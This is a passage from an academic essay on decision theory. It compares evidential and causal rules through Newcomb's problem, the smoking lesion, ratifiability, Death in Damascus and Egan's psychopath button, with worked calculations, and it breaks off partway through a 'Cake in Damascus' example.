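*Heart of DARCness* (2019), a companion paper by the same two philosophers, defends a version of Levi's view against Hájek, who had renamed it the DARC thesis, for "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences". They think gaps in an agent's credences are ordinary. Suppose Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. Over lunch she learned something relevant, and she is still thinking it over. Calling her 75% confident now would be misleading, but she has no new figure yet.

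The comparison is imperfect, because Miss Marple has new evidence and the woman with the wine list does not. Liu and Price deal with this by appealing to what philosophers call transparency. When someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you consider whether it is raining rather than examine your mind. Likewise, when someone asks what you are going to do and you haven't decided, you consider what to do. Liu and Price imagine the owner of a guest house asking whether you will have toast this morning, and then whether you *expect* to order toast. While you are still making up your mind, the second question just repeats the first.

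*Prediction and Decision* (2026) similarly distinguishes deciding from predicting. A decision, like a prediction, gives you a view of your future, but you base that view on your reasons for acting rather than on evidence of what is likely. If you believe neuroscientists who have put a chip in your brain and say they will send you for a walk at lunchtime, for example, you can predict the walk without having decided to take it.

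This explains why it is odd to consult your own track record to find out what you are about to choose, but it doesn't show that the record has stopped being evidence. The dispute is not only about words, because Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem, as people usually describe it, is not a proper decision problem. His reason is that it requires the agent to have credences about her own acts. Whether he is right depends on the decision rule she uses.

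### What Jeffrey's rule needs

If conditional credences are defined as ratios, Jeffrey's rule requires C(A) to be above zero, but the size of C(A) makes no difference as long as the ratio stays the same. An agent with a credence of 0.5 in taking one box, and 0.495 in taking one box and finding the million, has a credence of 0.99 in finding the million given that she takes one box. So does an agent whose credences are 0.2 and 0.198. For both agents, taking one box has a V of $990,000.

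Hájek prefers to treat conditional credences as basic rather than define them as ratios of unconditional ones. Rabinowicz points out that an agent could then have credences conditional on each of her options without having any credences about which option she will choose. Levi accepts that a theory of this kind is compatible with his thesis, but he denies that it is Jeffrey's theory, because Jeffrey gave probabilities to all propositions, including those about the agent's own acts.

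Levi objects to the way people describe the predictor in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent knows only that 99% of the people predicted to take one box do so, and that 99% of those predicted to take both do so. To work out how likely the million is if she takes one box, she also needs a credence about which prediction the predictor made. Together with the two percentages, that credence gives her a credence about her own act. If she gives each prediction a credence of 0.5, for example, her credence in taking one box must be 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5.

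Rabinowicz shows that, in general, an agent's credences in the predictions given her acts, together with her credences in the acts given the predictions, are enough to fix her credences in the acts. If she thinks the predictor is 99% reliable in both directions, her credence in taking one box must be 0.5. But Jeffrey's rule uses only her credences in the predictions given her acts. If she knows how often the predictor is right about people who take one box, and how often about people who take both, she can apply the rule without any credence about which option she will take.

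### What Lewis's rule needs

If the agent has act credences, the laws of probability connect them to the unconditional credences that Lewis's rule uses:

C(K) = Σ C(K|A) · C(A)

The sum runs over her options, and her act credences make a difference to it only if her acts are evidence about K. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% reliable predictor, if p is her credence that she will take one box, the formula gives:

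C(M) = 0.01 + 0.98p

The equation also determines p from her credence in the million. Suppose she tries to avoid thinking about her own choice by asking how often the predictor fills the box, and adopts the answer, 0.6, as her credence in the million. That commits her to p = 0.59/0.98, or about 0.602. This is why Hájek says that Lewis's rule also needs act credences. Without them she can't have credences in hypotheses that she takes to be correlated with her acts, and so can't work out U.

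In Newcomb's problem she doesn't need the figures, since taking both boxes has the higher U for every p. This depends on the payoffs in the problem, and the rule doesn't guarantee it in general. The difference in U between two acts is the average difference in their payoffs across the hypotheses, weighted by C(K). The weights can therefore change which act has the higher U when each act does better under some hypothesis, but not when one act does better under every hypothesis.

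A small change to the payoffs shows this. Suppose that taking both boxes still adds $1,000 when the million is there, but costs the agent a $1,000 fine when it isn't. Then:

U(two boxes) − U(one box) = 1,000 × C(M) − 1,000 × (1 − C(M)) = 1,960p − 980

If p is 0.1, taking one box is better by $784, and if p is 0.9, taking both is better by the same amount. Lewis's rule now recommends whichever act she thinks she is less likely to perform. Jeffrey's rule gives $990,000 for one box and $9,020 for both, whatever p is.

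### Refusing, setting aside or using act credences

An agent who refuses to have credences about her own acts can still follow a version of Jeffrey's rule if she treats conditional credences as basic. She can also follow Lewis's rule when one act does better under every dependency hypothesis, as in the original Newcomb's problem. But in the version with the fine, she can't use Lewis's rule to choose, because she has no credence about whether the million is there.

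She could instead have act credences and keep them out of the calculation. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, defends something like this with the example of a would-be marathon runner who has kept only 30% of her past exercise resolutions. Vavova thinks the runner would be wrong to treat this like a 30% chance of winning a place in a lottery, because sticking to the training is up to her. But her record should still affect how she plans for it, for example by giving her a reason to arrange some support. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) also argues against a blanket ban on self-prediction in deliberation.

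That is sensible advice about resolutions, and it suits Jeffrey's rule, which ignores the size of p. It is harder to combine with Lewis's rule. Joyce says that act credences do no harm as long as the agent doesn't use them to calculate the expected utility of any act. In the version with the fine, the agent does use them, because calculating either U requires C(M), which depends on p.

A follower of Lewis's rule who wants an answer in such cases therefore has to use her credences about her own acts. The drawback is that the answer may change as she makes up her mind. If she starts out 90% confident that she will take one box, the rule recommends taking both. As she becomes more confident that she will take both, her credence that the million is there falls until the rule recommends taking one. Brian Skyrms and Frank Arntzenius, whose theories Hájek cites in favour of act credences, treat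 deliberation as this kind of revision, in which the agent becomes more confident that she will take the option that currently looks better, recalculates, and repeats this until her credences stop changing.

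## Checking whether self-knowledge removes the correlation

Jeffrey's rule recommends taking one box because the agent's choice is evidence about what the predictor did. The strength of that evidence is usually estimated from other people's results, such as the 99% of past one-boxers who found a million. But those figures leave out what the agent knows about herself, and a correlation that holds across a population can disappear for someone who knows why she is inclined to act as she does. If it always disappeared, Jeffrey's rule would recommend taking both boxes, as Lewis's rule does.

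### The smoking lesion

Philosophers usually approach this question through a fictional case in which a lesion causes lung cancer and also tends to make its carriers smoke, while smoking itself does no harm. Susan would rather smoke than abstain, whether or not she has the lesion. Arif Ahmed, who defends Jeffrey's rule, thinks she clearly should smoke, and Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, knows of nobody who disagrees.

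Yet Jeffrey's rule seems to forbid smoking. Suppose that 20% of people have the lesion, and that 90% of them smoke, compared with 30% of everyone else. Of every 1,000 people, 180 with the lesion and 240 without it smoke, so 180 of the 420 smokers have the lesion, or 43%. Only 20 of the 580 non-smokers have it, or 3%. If having the lesion is worth −1,000 to Susan and smoking is worth 10, then V(smoke) is about −419 and V(abstain) is about −34.

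Now suppose that the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving. All 200 carriers have the craving, and so do 200 of the other 800 people. Of those with the craving, 90% smoke; of those without it, 10% do. The totals are the same as before, but they divide like this:

| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Craving | 360 people, 180 with the lesion | 40 people, 20 with the lesion |
| No craving | 60 people, none with the lesion | 540 people, none with the lesion |

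If Susan notices that she has the craving, her chance of having the lesion is 50% whether or not she smokes. Smoking would give her no further evidence of the lesion, so the craving screens off the act from the lesion, and V(smoke) is now higher by 10. If she notices no craving, she doesn't have the lesion, and smoking is again better by 10. This is the "tickle" defence of Jeffrey's rule, the tickle being the craving.

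The defence works only if the lesion influences smoking solely through the craving. If the lesion also weakened people's resistance to the craving, carriers would be more common among cravers who smoked than among those who didn't, and smoking would again be evidence of the lesion. Neal suspects that the defence is "too clever" in any case, and that people who tell Susan to smoke are reasoning causally and finding an evidential justification afterwards. Ahmed says that if Susan can feel the tickle, she isn't in a real smoking lesion case, meaning one that could help us choose between the two theories.

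### Knowing your beliefs and desires

The agent in Newcomb's problem may feel nothing like Susan's craving. In the early 1980s Ellery Eells proposed a more general defence, which relies on the agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. Huttegger (2023) sets out the argument in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. If an agent's choice is correlated with a prediction that it doesn't affect, the two presumably have a common cause, some feature of the agent that the predictor has detected. Eells assumes that such a cause can influence a rational person's choice only by giving her beliefs and desires that make that choice look best. He also assumes that the agent believes this and knows what her beliefs and desires are. That knowledge, which Eells calls a metatickle, plays the same role as Susan's craving. Once the agent has it, her choice gives her no further evidence about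 the common cause, so C(M|A1) equals C(M|A2) and taking both boxes has the higher V by 1,000.

The argument makes the doubtful assumption that the cause works only through beliefs and desires. Neal describes a world in which everyone wants to smoke, knows about the lesion, and knows that smoking is harmless. Interviewers find no difference in what smokers and non-smokers believe or want, but smokers still get more cancer. The best explanation would be that the lesion affects how people decide, for example by inclining them towards Lewis's rule. Susan could then know all her beliefs and desires and still learn something from her choice about whether she has the lesion.

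Eells thought this impossible among rational people, because they would all use the right rule whether or not they had the lesion. As Neal says, that requires everyone to have worked out which rule is right, and people who have thought carefully about Newcomb's problem for decades still disagree. Neal's point matters even more in Newcomb's problem than in the medical case. Everyone who faces the boxes wants the money and knows the set-up, so the predictor must mostly be picking up differences in how people reason.

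Eells could add the agent's decision rule to the list of things she knows, as Jeffrey's version of the argument did. But on Lewis's account, an agent who knows all of that is already implicitly sure of what she will do, so V is undefined for the other option. An agent who knows enough to remove the correlation therefore seems to have no decision left to make.

Lewis accepted the defence for ideal agents, granting that "a Newcomb problem cannot arise for a fully rational agent" if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought that decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Such a person may be unable to tell how strong her beliefs and desires are until she acts, or something besides them may influence her. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter similarly objected that a rational agent may lack the self-knowledge the defence requires.

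A mistake about one's own mind can cost money even where there is no predictor. In *Decision Theory Without Luminosity*, Jane has a credence of 0.5 that it will rain, but she thinks there is only a 0.5 chance that this is her credence. She is offered a bet that pays $2 if her credence in rain is *not* 0.5 and loses her $1 if it is. She takes it because its expected value is 50 cents, but she is bound to lose, as is anyone with her credences who takes the bet.

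The proposed remedy is a "self-confident" rule, which evaluates acts by the agent's credences conditional on the credences, utilities and options she actually has, whether or not she knows what they are. Under this rule, Jane would refuse the bet. If Susan hasn't noticed her own desire, and the lesion influences her only through it, a self-confident version of Jeffrey's rule still takes the desire into account and recommends smoking. This answers part of Lewis's objection, since the partly rational agent gets the advice that Eells wanted. She may not be able to work out that advice, though. Defenders of self-confident rules admit this and reply that every decision rule is sometimes hard to follow.

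### Ratifiable acts

Jeffrey's proposal in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision* requires less self-knowledge, because the agent doesn't need to know why she is inclined one way or the other. She supposes that she has made a final decision to perform an act, and asks whether that act would still be at least as good as the alternatives. If so, the act is ratifiable, and Jeffrey advised choosing ratifiable acts.

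Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and foresees people's final decisions. The expected values are:

| | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Having decided on one box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Having decided on both | $10,000 | $11,000 |

In each row, she has already learned what she can about the opaque box from her decision, and the act adds no more evidence. If she has decided on one box, she would get $1,000 more by taking both, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. If she has decided on both, she has no reason to change, so two-boxing is the only ratifiable act. An evidentialist therefore seems to reach Lewis's answer by calculating V in the usual way.

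The comparison relies on cases in which someone decides on one act and performs the other. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that such slips might be correlated. In Lewis's example, two people are in separate rooms, and each gets the million if and only if the other leaves the thousand. Suppose each is sure that they will both make the same decision. One time in a hundred, a person's hand does the opposite of what she decided, and when one slips, the other slips too 90% of the time.

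If she has decided to take the thousand and does, the other person has almost certainly taken his, and her expected value is about $2,000. If she has decided to take it but leaves it by mistake, he has probably made the same mistake, and her expected value is $900,000. So taking the thousand is not ratifiable. Leaving it is ratifiable, because if she has decided to leave it, she can expect about $999,000 if she does and $101,000 if she takes it by mistake. Jeffrey's test now recommends leaving the thousand, which it was meant to exclude, although nothing either person does affects the other.

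If the agent ignores slips because nobody can choose to slip, she compares only decisions that she carries out. The original problem then returns, because her decision is itself evidence of what the other person decided.

Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gives a definition that avoids the problem:

U(B|A) = Σ C(K|A) · V(B and K)

An act A is ratifiable if U(A|A) is at least as high as U(B|A) for every alternative B. The agent updates her credences in the states on the supposition that she does A, then keeps those credences fixed while she compares A with the alternatives. In the case of the two rooms, taking the thousand is better by $1,000 whatever the other person does, so it is the only ratifiable act, with or without slips. But she must first pick out states that her acts don't influence, which takes causal judgment, and Jeffrey had designed his theory to do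 without causal notions.

Even with this definition, ratifiability doesn't make the two rules agree. Skyrms imagines a nice demon who rewards the agent only if he has predicted her act correctly, with 1 for the first act and 2 for the second. She is certain that he is right and 90% confident that she will do the first act. The first act has a V of 1 and the second a V of 2, and neither changes as she deliberates. But as she becomes certain that she will do the first act, its U approaches 1 and the U of the second falls to 0. Both acts are ratifiable, and the rules still disagree. Skyrms proves that no model of deliberation can make the rules agree from every starting point, provided that credences change continuously and never expose the agent to a set of bets on which she is sure to lose.

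Self-knowledge has a more drastic effect in Newcomb's problem. If an agent knows from the start that she will end up maximizing U, she can give no credence to an act that isn't ratifiable. She is then certain that she will take both boxes, so V(one box) is undefined before she begins deliberating.

### Letting the correlation fade

Eells's idea might still work for an agent who starts out undecided and comes to know herself as she deliberates. In the 1980s Skyrms tested this with a model of deliberation that uses V to compare the acts at each step. To represent Eells's idea, he let the gap between C(M|A1) and C(M|A2) shrink as the agent approached certainty about which act she would choose.

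The model didn't give the result Eells wanted. Taking one box has the higher V as long as the gap is more than 0.001, which is the thousand divided by the million. An undecided agent faces a much wider gap and leans towards one box. As she gets more confident, the gap narrows to 0.001, the two acts tie, and she stops there, nearly sure of taking one box. If her confidence then shifts slightly in either direction, it returns to the same point. She becomes certain of taking both only if she started out nearly certain of it.

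Huttegger changes one assumption in Skyrms's model. In Skyrms's version, the gap between the agent's two conditional credences depends on how confident she is about her act, so the gap stops changing when her confidence does. In Huttegger's, the two credences move towards each other whenever they differ, and stay equal once they meet. This represents an agent who keeps learning about her own attitudes even when the acts are tied. Suppose she starts with conditional credences of 0.99 and 0.01, a gap of 0.98, and the gap halves every round. Taking one box still looks better after nine rounds. After the tenth, the gap is just under 0.001 and taking both looks better. Her confidence then shifts towards taking both, until she is certain that she will.

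The simplest version of the model requires the two conditional credences to add up to 1, so they meet at 0.5. Oddly, the agent ends up sure that she will take both boxes but gives a 50% chance that the million is there, although she began by trusting the predictor. Huttegger calls this an artefact of the requirement. He drops the requirement in a fuller version, where a further assumption can bring both credences down to 0.

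The model provides an answer to Skyrms, because it describes a gradual process of deliberation that reaches the result Eells wanted. It doesn't show that real deliberation works this way. The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the gap keeps closing, and the gap has to close almost completely. If self-knowledge removed 99% of the original gap, 0.0098 would remain, and the expected value of taking one box would still be $8,800 higher.

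Huttegger allows that the gap may stay open if the agent believes that the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she does. In his terms, she then doesn't see herself as acting with "integrity", because she thinks that something other than her credences, her utilities and the rule she endorses is influencing her choice. He replies to Lewis that we should compare the best version of each theory, not the versions that people with limited self-knowledge can manage. That is a reasonable way to compare theories, but it is little help to someone with good evidence that the predictor understands her better than she understands herself. Huttegger accepts that she may deliberate by Jeffrey's rule and still take one box.

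### Predictors who sort people into groups

Neal rules out tickles from the start, by making their absence part of the definition of Newcomb's problem. In a genuine case, he says, nothing the agent knows while deliberating should change her credence that the prediction is correct, given either choice:

C(correct|one box and B) = C(correct|both boxes and B) = R

Here B is everything she knows that might be relevant. It could include a headache, a dislike of her decision theory course, or a first inclination to take one box.

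A story that Neal takes from Viger, Hefer and Viger fails this condition. A student faces the boxes, and the predictor has asked her only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy, which she is. She takes both boxes and gets $1,000, and her choice is presented as laughable. But she knows that most philosophy students take both boxes, so before choosing she could work out that the opaque box was empty. Her choice was no further evidence, and taking the thousand was right under both rules.

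Neal argues that a predictor with ordinary information could satisfy the condition. Suppose that 80% of the population belong to a large group in which 5% would take one box, and 20% to a small group in which 55% would. A predictor that expects each person to choose as most of their group does will be right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To be equally accurate about both, it can predict one box for everyone in the small group and for a random 13.9% of the large group. It is then right about 77% of both, far above the 50.05% at which Jeffrey's rule starts to recommend one box.

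To find out how the groups behave, the predictor would have to run trials and lie to participants about how accurate it already was, adjusting the claim until it came true. Neal admits that this would be expensive and ethically dubious, but it needs only existing technology. He also cites a 1992 experiment in which Shafir and Tversky falsely told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choices from their earlier answers. The researchers later found a simple rule, based on those answers, that matched 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Its accuracy on other people would probably be lower, since they had chosen the rule to fit these 40.

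What the agent should do by Jeffrey's rule depends on whether she knows which group she is in:

| | V(one box) | V(both boxes) |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't know her group | $770,000 | $231,000 |
| She knows she is in the large group | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| She knows she is in the small group | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

This assumes that she knows how the predictor treats each group. Her group then has the same role as Susan's craving, and once she knows which group she is in, her choice gives her no further evidence about the million. She is unlikely to know her group if the predictor uses something like brain volume or a combination of genes.

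Real people also know a lot about themselves that the predictor doesn't, which Neal considers the main threat to his condition. His calculations suggest that this knowledge would often bring the condition closer to failing, but that it would still hold. In one example with a 70% accurate predictor, an agent with a private trait that 20% of people share should be only 56% confident in the prediction, which is still enough for Jeffrey's rule to favour one box. In a more lopsided case, where the agent starts with strong opinions about how different groups choose, her confidence is 77% if she takes one box and 29% if she takes both. The average is 53%, so Jeffrey's rule still favours one box. As Neal says, it is an empirical question whether anyone could set up a real case that met the condition, but he needs only one that we can easily imagine.

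### Why Neal would take both boxes

To argue for taking both boxes, Neal first describes an "impersonal" problem in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everyone. It fills all the opaque boxes if most people would take one box, and otherwise leaves them empty. Participants know that 80% of people would make the same choice, but not which choice. Someone who sees herself as typical will treat her own choice as a sign of what most people would do, so her credence that her opaque box holds the million is 0.8 if she takes one box and 0.2 if she takes both. Jeffrey's rule therefore favours taking one box, with an expected payoff of $800,000 against $201,000 for taking both.

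But in this problem, if anyone gets the million, everyone does. Two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers in their population, although they expected to be poor and the one-boxers expected to be rich. So the taunt "why ain'cha rich?" doesn't work against two-boxers within any one population. An evidentialist can still compare populations and point out that people do far better where most of them take one box. A participant can't move to another population by choosing differently, but she doesn't know which one she is in, and her choice is evidence about that.

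Neal then returns to the predictor who uses groups. He argues that if the agent knew exactly how her choice was connected to the prediction, she should clearly take both boxes. This holds for every possible connection, so she should take both even if she doesn't know which connection is real. The table above has this pattern. Taking both boxes comes out ahead in each group, but taking one comes out ahead when she doesn't know her group.

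Ahmed rejects the inference from what an agent should choose once she knows her group to what she should choose before she knows it. Her choice is evidence of what is in the box only before she learns her group, so he thinks it can be rational to choose differently afterwards. Assuming that this change in the evidence makes no practical difference would beg the question against Jeffrey's rule. Neal answers with the case of the lesion that affects how people decide. If Susan could pay a small sum to find out whether she had the lesion, Jeffrey's rule would apparently tell her to pay and then to smoke whatever the result. He calls this "clearly irrational". The example is a challenge for evidentialists, but someone who accepts Ahmed's distinction can also accept that Susan should pay, because the information changes what smoking is evidence for.

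### When the predictor simulates you

So far the predictors have been only moderately accurate. Neal thinks a predictor who was right 99.99% of the time would have to simulate each participant's thoughts in detail. Some people's choices depend on whether a memory happens to surface or a pencil breaks during a calculation, and group statistics can't account for that.

He also assumes that a detailed enough simulation of a person would be conscious, and that its experience would be just like hers. Lewis had suggested copying the agent as a way to predict her, but he didn't consider that she might be the copy. If she can't tell, she no longer knows that the box was filled before she chose. When the real participant takes one box, she loses $1,000. When the simulation takes one box, the predictor puts a million in the real participant's box. Neal gives each possibility a credence of 0.5 and assumes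 that the simulation wants the real participant to be rich. Then:

U(one box) − U(both boxes) = 0.5 × (−1,000) + 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 499,500

Lewis's rule now favours one box, whatever the value of R. Jeffrey's rule does too, by a margin of 999,000 × R. If Neal is right, the strong appeal of one-boxing when the predictor is nearly perfect is not evidence against causal decision theory.

The result doesn't depend much on the 0.5. If *s* is the agent's credence that she is the simulation, taking one box has the higher U whenever *s* is greater than 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The simulation also doesn't need to care about the real participant as much as about itself. At *s* = 0.5, taking one box still has the higher U if the simulation values the participant's dollars at more than a thousandth of what the participant does.

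The assumptions behind the calculation are less secure. Someone who thinks a simulation would have no experiences can conclude from her own that she is the real participant. Neal would then treat the case like prediction by groups and tell her to take both boxes. Lewis's rule again recommends both if she would stop caring about the real participant when she supposes that she is the simulation. Neal finds it bizarre for someone who can't be sure which of the two she is to stop caring in this way.

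Near-perfect prediction also probably doesn't require simulation. Neal's examples show that a predictor may need to simulate people whose thoughts are easily diverted, but a population might contain very few of them. If people settled their views years ago, a predictor could be right about them almost every time just by reading what they had published. Neal can exclude this case by his own condition, since an author who has defended two-boxing in print already knows what the predictor expected of her. He can't use that condition to exclude a case where the predictor relies on a feature of the agent's brain that almost always fixes her choice but is hidden from her.

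Neal doubts on empirical grounds that such a feature exists, and the same grounds cast doubt on whether a person could be simulated accurately. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a person, and he suspects that even a very good simulation would sometimes choose differently from the original. (A program on an ordinary computer could be copied exactly, but he treats that as a separate problem.) If the hidden feature did exist, the agent would face a nearly perfect predictor with no reason to wonder whether she was a simulation, and under Lewis's rule she should take both boxes.

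## Using Lewis's rule when beliefs shift as you decide

In the version of Newcomb's problem with a fine, Lewis's rule recommends whichever act the agent thinks she is less likely to perform, so its advice can change as soon as she starts to follow it. Several well-known objections to the rule rely on this kind of instability.

### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper introduced the standard example in 1978, and Armendt (2019) quotes their version in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*. A man in Damascus meets Death, who looks surprised and says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

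Now suppose the man knows how Death works. Death goes to the city written in his appointment book. The entry was made weeks ago, based on a reliable prediction. The man dies if and only if he is in that city. His choice can't change the entry, but it is strong evidence of which city is in the book.

Suppose that the prediction is 90% accurate whichever city he chooses, that survival is worth 1 to him and death 0, and that the journey to Aleppo costs 0.1. If p is his credence that he will go to Aleppo, then:

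C(Death in Aleppo) = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

He survives in Damascus if Death is in Aleppo, and in Aleppo if Death is in Damascus. So:

U(Damascus) = 0.1 + 0.8p

U(Aleppo) = 1 − (0.1 + 0.8p) − 0.1 = 0.8 − 0.8p

| p | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.4375 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 |

The more confident he is that he will go to one city, the better the other looks. Neither act is ratifiable, since a final decision for either city would make him wish he were going to the other. Under Jeffrey's rule, however, V(Aleppo) is 0 and V(Damascus) is 0.1 at every value of p, so he should stay in Damascus and save himself the journey.

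### Applying the rule once

The simplest way to use Lewis's rule here is to apply it to the credences the man has when he first considers the question. If he starts at p = 0.5, Damascus has the higher U and he should stay. But once he has decided to stay, he should be about 90% confident that Death is in Damascus too. By the same rule he should then go to Aleppo, which now has a U of 0.8, against 0.1 for Damascus.

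Gallow is most disturbed by how predictable this reversal is. Before deciding, the man could work out that deciding to stay would be evidence that Death was in Damascus. Under Lewis's rule, that evidence doesn't count until he has decided, and then it counts as a reason to reconsider. Gallow thinks a theory of rational choice should base its recommendations on all the relevant information available.

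Armendt defends the rule as it stands. He thinks the second recommendation updates the first in light of new information, and doesn't show that the first was a mistake. Each is correct for the beliefs the man has at the time. The man may stop deliberating because he gets tired, runs out of time or has something else to do, and the rational act is then the one with the highest U by his current credences.

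This always gives an answer, but the answer can depend on when the man has to act. He should leave for Aleppo if p is 0.43 at that moment, but stay if p is 0.44. Armendt accepts this and denies that either answer is counterintuitive given what the man believes at the time.

### Revising credences until they settle

The alternative is to let the man keep revising his credences and recalculating until he has finished deliberating. Skyrms requires only that the revisions "seek the good": the man raises his credence in an act only if it currently looks better than the status quo, the value he expects from the problem as a whole. With two acts, this means he becomes more confident that he will do the one that currently looks better.

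A simple rule of this kind adds the difference between the two utilities, U(Aleppo) − U(Damascus) = 0.7 − 1.6p, to the man's current p in each round. If he starts at 0.5, he moves to 0.4, then 0.46, 0.424 and 0.4456, approaching 0.4375, where the difference is zero and he has no reason to change. If his steps are a quarter larger, he alternates between 0.5 and 0.375 and never settles. Armendt notes that continuous revision always reaches the equilibrium in this problem, while revision in steps may need further assumptions to reach it, such as that the steps shrink over time.

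Frank Arntzenius (2008) and James Joyce (2012) both hold that an agent should judge her options from the equilibrium, but Armendt explains that their reasons differ. Arntzenius thinks that an ideally rational person would never have the wrong credences, so she must already be at equilibrium. The model of deliberation only helps us see that such a state exists. Joyce relies on a requirement he calls Full Information, which says that if an agent can get information that matters to her decision without giving anything up, she must take it into account before choosing. At p = 0.5, the man can learn something by noticing that Damascus looks better and asking what this suggests about where he will go. Until he has worked that out, he isn't in a position to act on the figures.

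Armendt objects that deliberation usually takes time or effort that the man could put into something else, such as saddling his camel. If more thought isn't worth that time or effort, acting on unsettled credences can be rational. Joyce can accept this, since Full Information covers only information that is freely available. Armendt also doubts that many people could find the equilibrium when a problem has several options and irregular payoffs.

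### What to do at the tie

At p = 0.4375, both cities have a U of 0.45. The man has stopped revising his credences but still doesn't know where to go.

Joyce holds that the acts are tied, so the man may pick either. Armendt concludes that someone who recognizes a problem of this kind can skip the deliberation and "just pick". Arntzenius thinks the man should perform a mixed act, with a probability of 0.4375 for Aleppo and 0.5625 for Damascus. He takes performing this act to be the same as acting while having those credences. Schwarz considers the idea that decision theory should recommend a state of mind instead of an act, and that the right state here is indecision. That may describe the man's state of mind well, but he will still be in one of the two cities tomorrow.

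If he breaks the tie in favour of Aleppo, he also has to avoid reopening the question, because U(Aleppo) falls towards 0 and U(Damascus) rises towards 0.9 as he becomes confident that he will go to Aleppo. Whichever city he picks, he can foresee wishing he had picked the other. Arntzenius counts foreseeable regret against an act, and thinks that an agent avoids it by being in equilibrium. Joyce and Armendt don't count it against an act, because doing so would rule out both cities in this problem.

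The man should expect less than 0.45 from picking. He should expect 0 if he goes to Aleppo and 0.1 if he stays, which gives about 0.056 when weighted by his equilibrium credences. His expectation is lower because being undecided doesn't make him unpredictable. If Death's predictions are 90% accurate, they must usually be right about how undecided people break ties.

In the original version, where the journey costs nothing, the man could get an even chance of survival by tossing a fair coin that Death can't foresee. William Harper pointed out in 1986 that tossing the coin is ratifiable in this version. But the problem may not include this option. In a version by Paul Weirich, Death would know if the man tossed a coin and would find him wherever he was.

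### The psychopath button

Death in Damascus is a hard choice on any view, so Lewis's rule doesn't obviously give the wrong answer there. Andy Egan (2007) offered examples in which he thought it clearly did. In one, quoted in *Egan and Agents*, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would much prefer a world without psychopaths, but he would rather live with them than die, and he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

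Let pressing be worth +10 to Paul if he is sane and −100 if he is a psychopath, and let not pressing be worth 0. If s is his credence that he is a psychopath, then:

U(press) = 10(1 − s) − 100s = 10 − 110s

Pressing therefore has the higher U only when s is below 1/11, or about 0.09. Paul starts out sure that he is an ordinary person who won't press. If s is 0.03, U(press) is 6.7 and Lewis's rule recommends pressing. But suppose his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.95 conditional on pressing and 0.01 conditional on not pressing. Then V(press) is 10 − 104.5 = −94.5, so Jeffrey's rule recommends not pressing.

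Egan thinks pressing the button would be irrational, and *Egan and Agents* reports that informal polls of philosophers with no training in decision theory strongly supported him. Lewis compared evidentialists to ostriches because they avoid acts that would bring bad news. The paper turns this jibe against Lewis, arguing that Paul would be just as much of an ostrich if he ignored what pressing the button would reveal about him, since that news concerns what the button would do.

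Joyce replies that Paul shouldn't act on his initial credences. If q is Paul's credence that he will press, his credence that he is a psychopath is s = 0.01 + 0.94q. As he leans towards pressing, s rises, and when it reaches 1/11, at q ≈ 0.086, both acts have a U of 0. The causal theory therefore allows a fully informed Paul to pick either act and doesn't require him to press. Joyce suggests that the strong intuition against pressing may come from loss aversion and the way Egan frames the choice.

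That answers the charge that the theory recommends pressing, but the theory still permits it. If Paul breaks the tie by pressing, he will almost certainly die, and most people who share Egan's intuition will want a theory that rules out pressing.

Armendt thinks the intuition comes from stopping halfway through deliberation. Discussing a similar example of Egan's, he argues that we begin with the agent's initial beliefs, notice that choosing the dangerous act would be bad news, and then judge the original recommendation by the new beliefs. But once the beliefs have changed, Lewis's rule no longer makes that recommendation. Egan had described the theory as "holding fixed our initial views" about causal structure, whereas Armendt says it should use current views. If we kept deliberating, we would find that deciding not to press is evidence of sanity, which makes pressing look better again.

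*On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory* similarly argues that Egan's verdict and the causal theory's apply to different descriptions of the case. But it also argues that a problem remains, because deciding means forming an intention, and the causal theory can recommend an intention that looks like a mistake as soon as the agent has formed it.

Egan's own explanation of the case doesn't work well either. He says that it is irrational to choose the option that you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome. Before Paul decides, he confidently expects *refraining* to cause the worse outcome, because he thinks he is sane. If we instead apply the principle to what he would expect after each choice, both options are irrational, since after refraining he would be 99% sure that pressing would have been better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arif Ahmed made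 a similar objection in 2012, arguing that Egan's analysis would make every option irrational in some other problems. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, had already argued that Egan's examples add nothing to whatever argument Newcomb's problem provides against the causal theory.

The principle doesn't account for the size of the mistake. If Paul presses, he should think that refraining would have been better by 94.5, but if he refrains, he should think that pressing would have been better by only 8.9.

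### Leanings that reinforce themselves

In both of these problems, leaning towards an act makes it look worse. The opposite can also happen. In Gallow's "Cake in Damascus", the traveller's fairy godmother has left cake in the city where she predicted the traveller would go. The godmother tends to guess Damascus, so the chance of finding cake there is 90% for someone who goes to Damascus, while the chance of finding it in Aleppo is only 60% for someone who goes to Aleppo. If cake is worth 10 and *a* is the traveller's credence that she will go to Aleppo, then:

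U(Aleppo) = 1 + 5a

U(Damascus) = 9 − 5a

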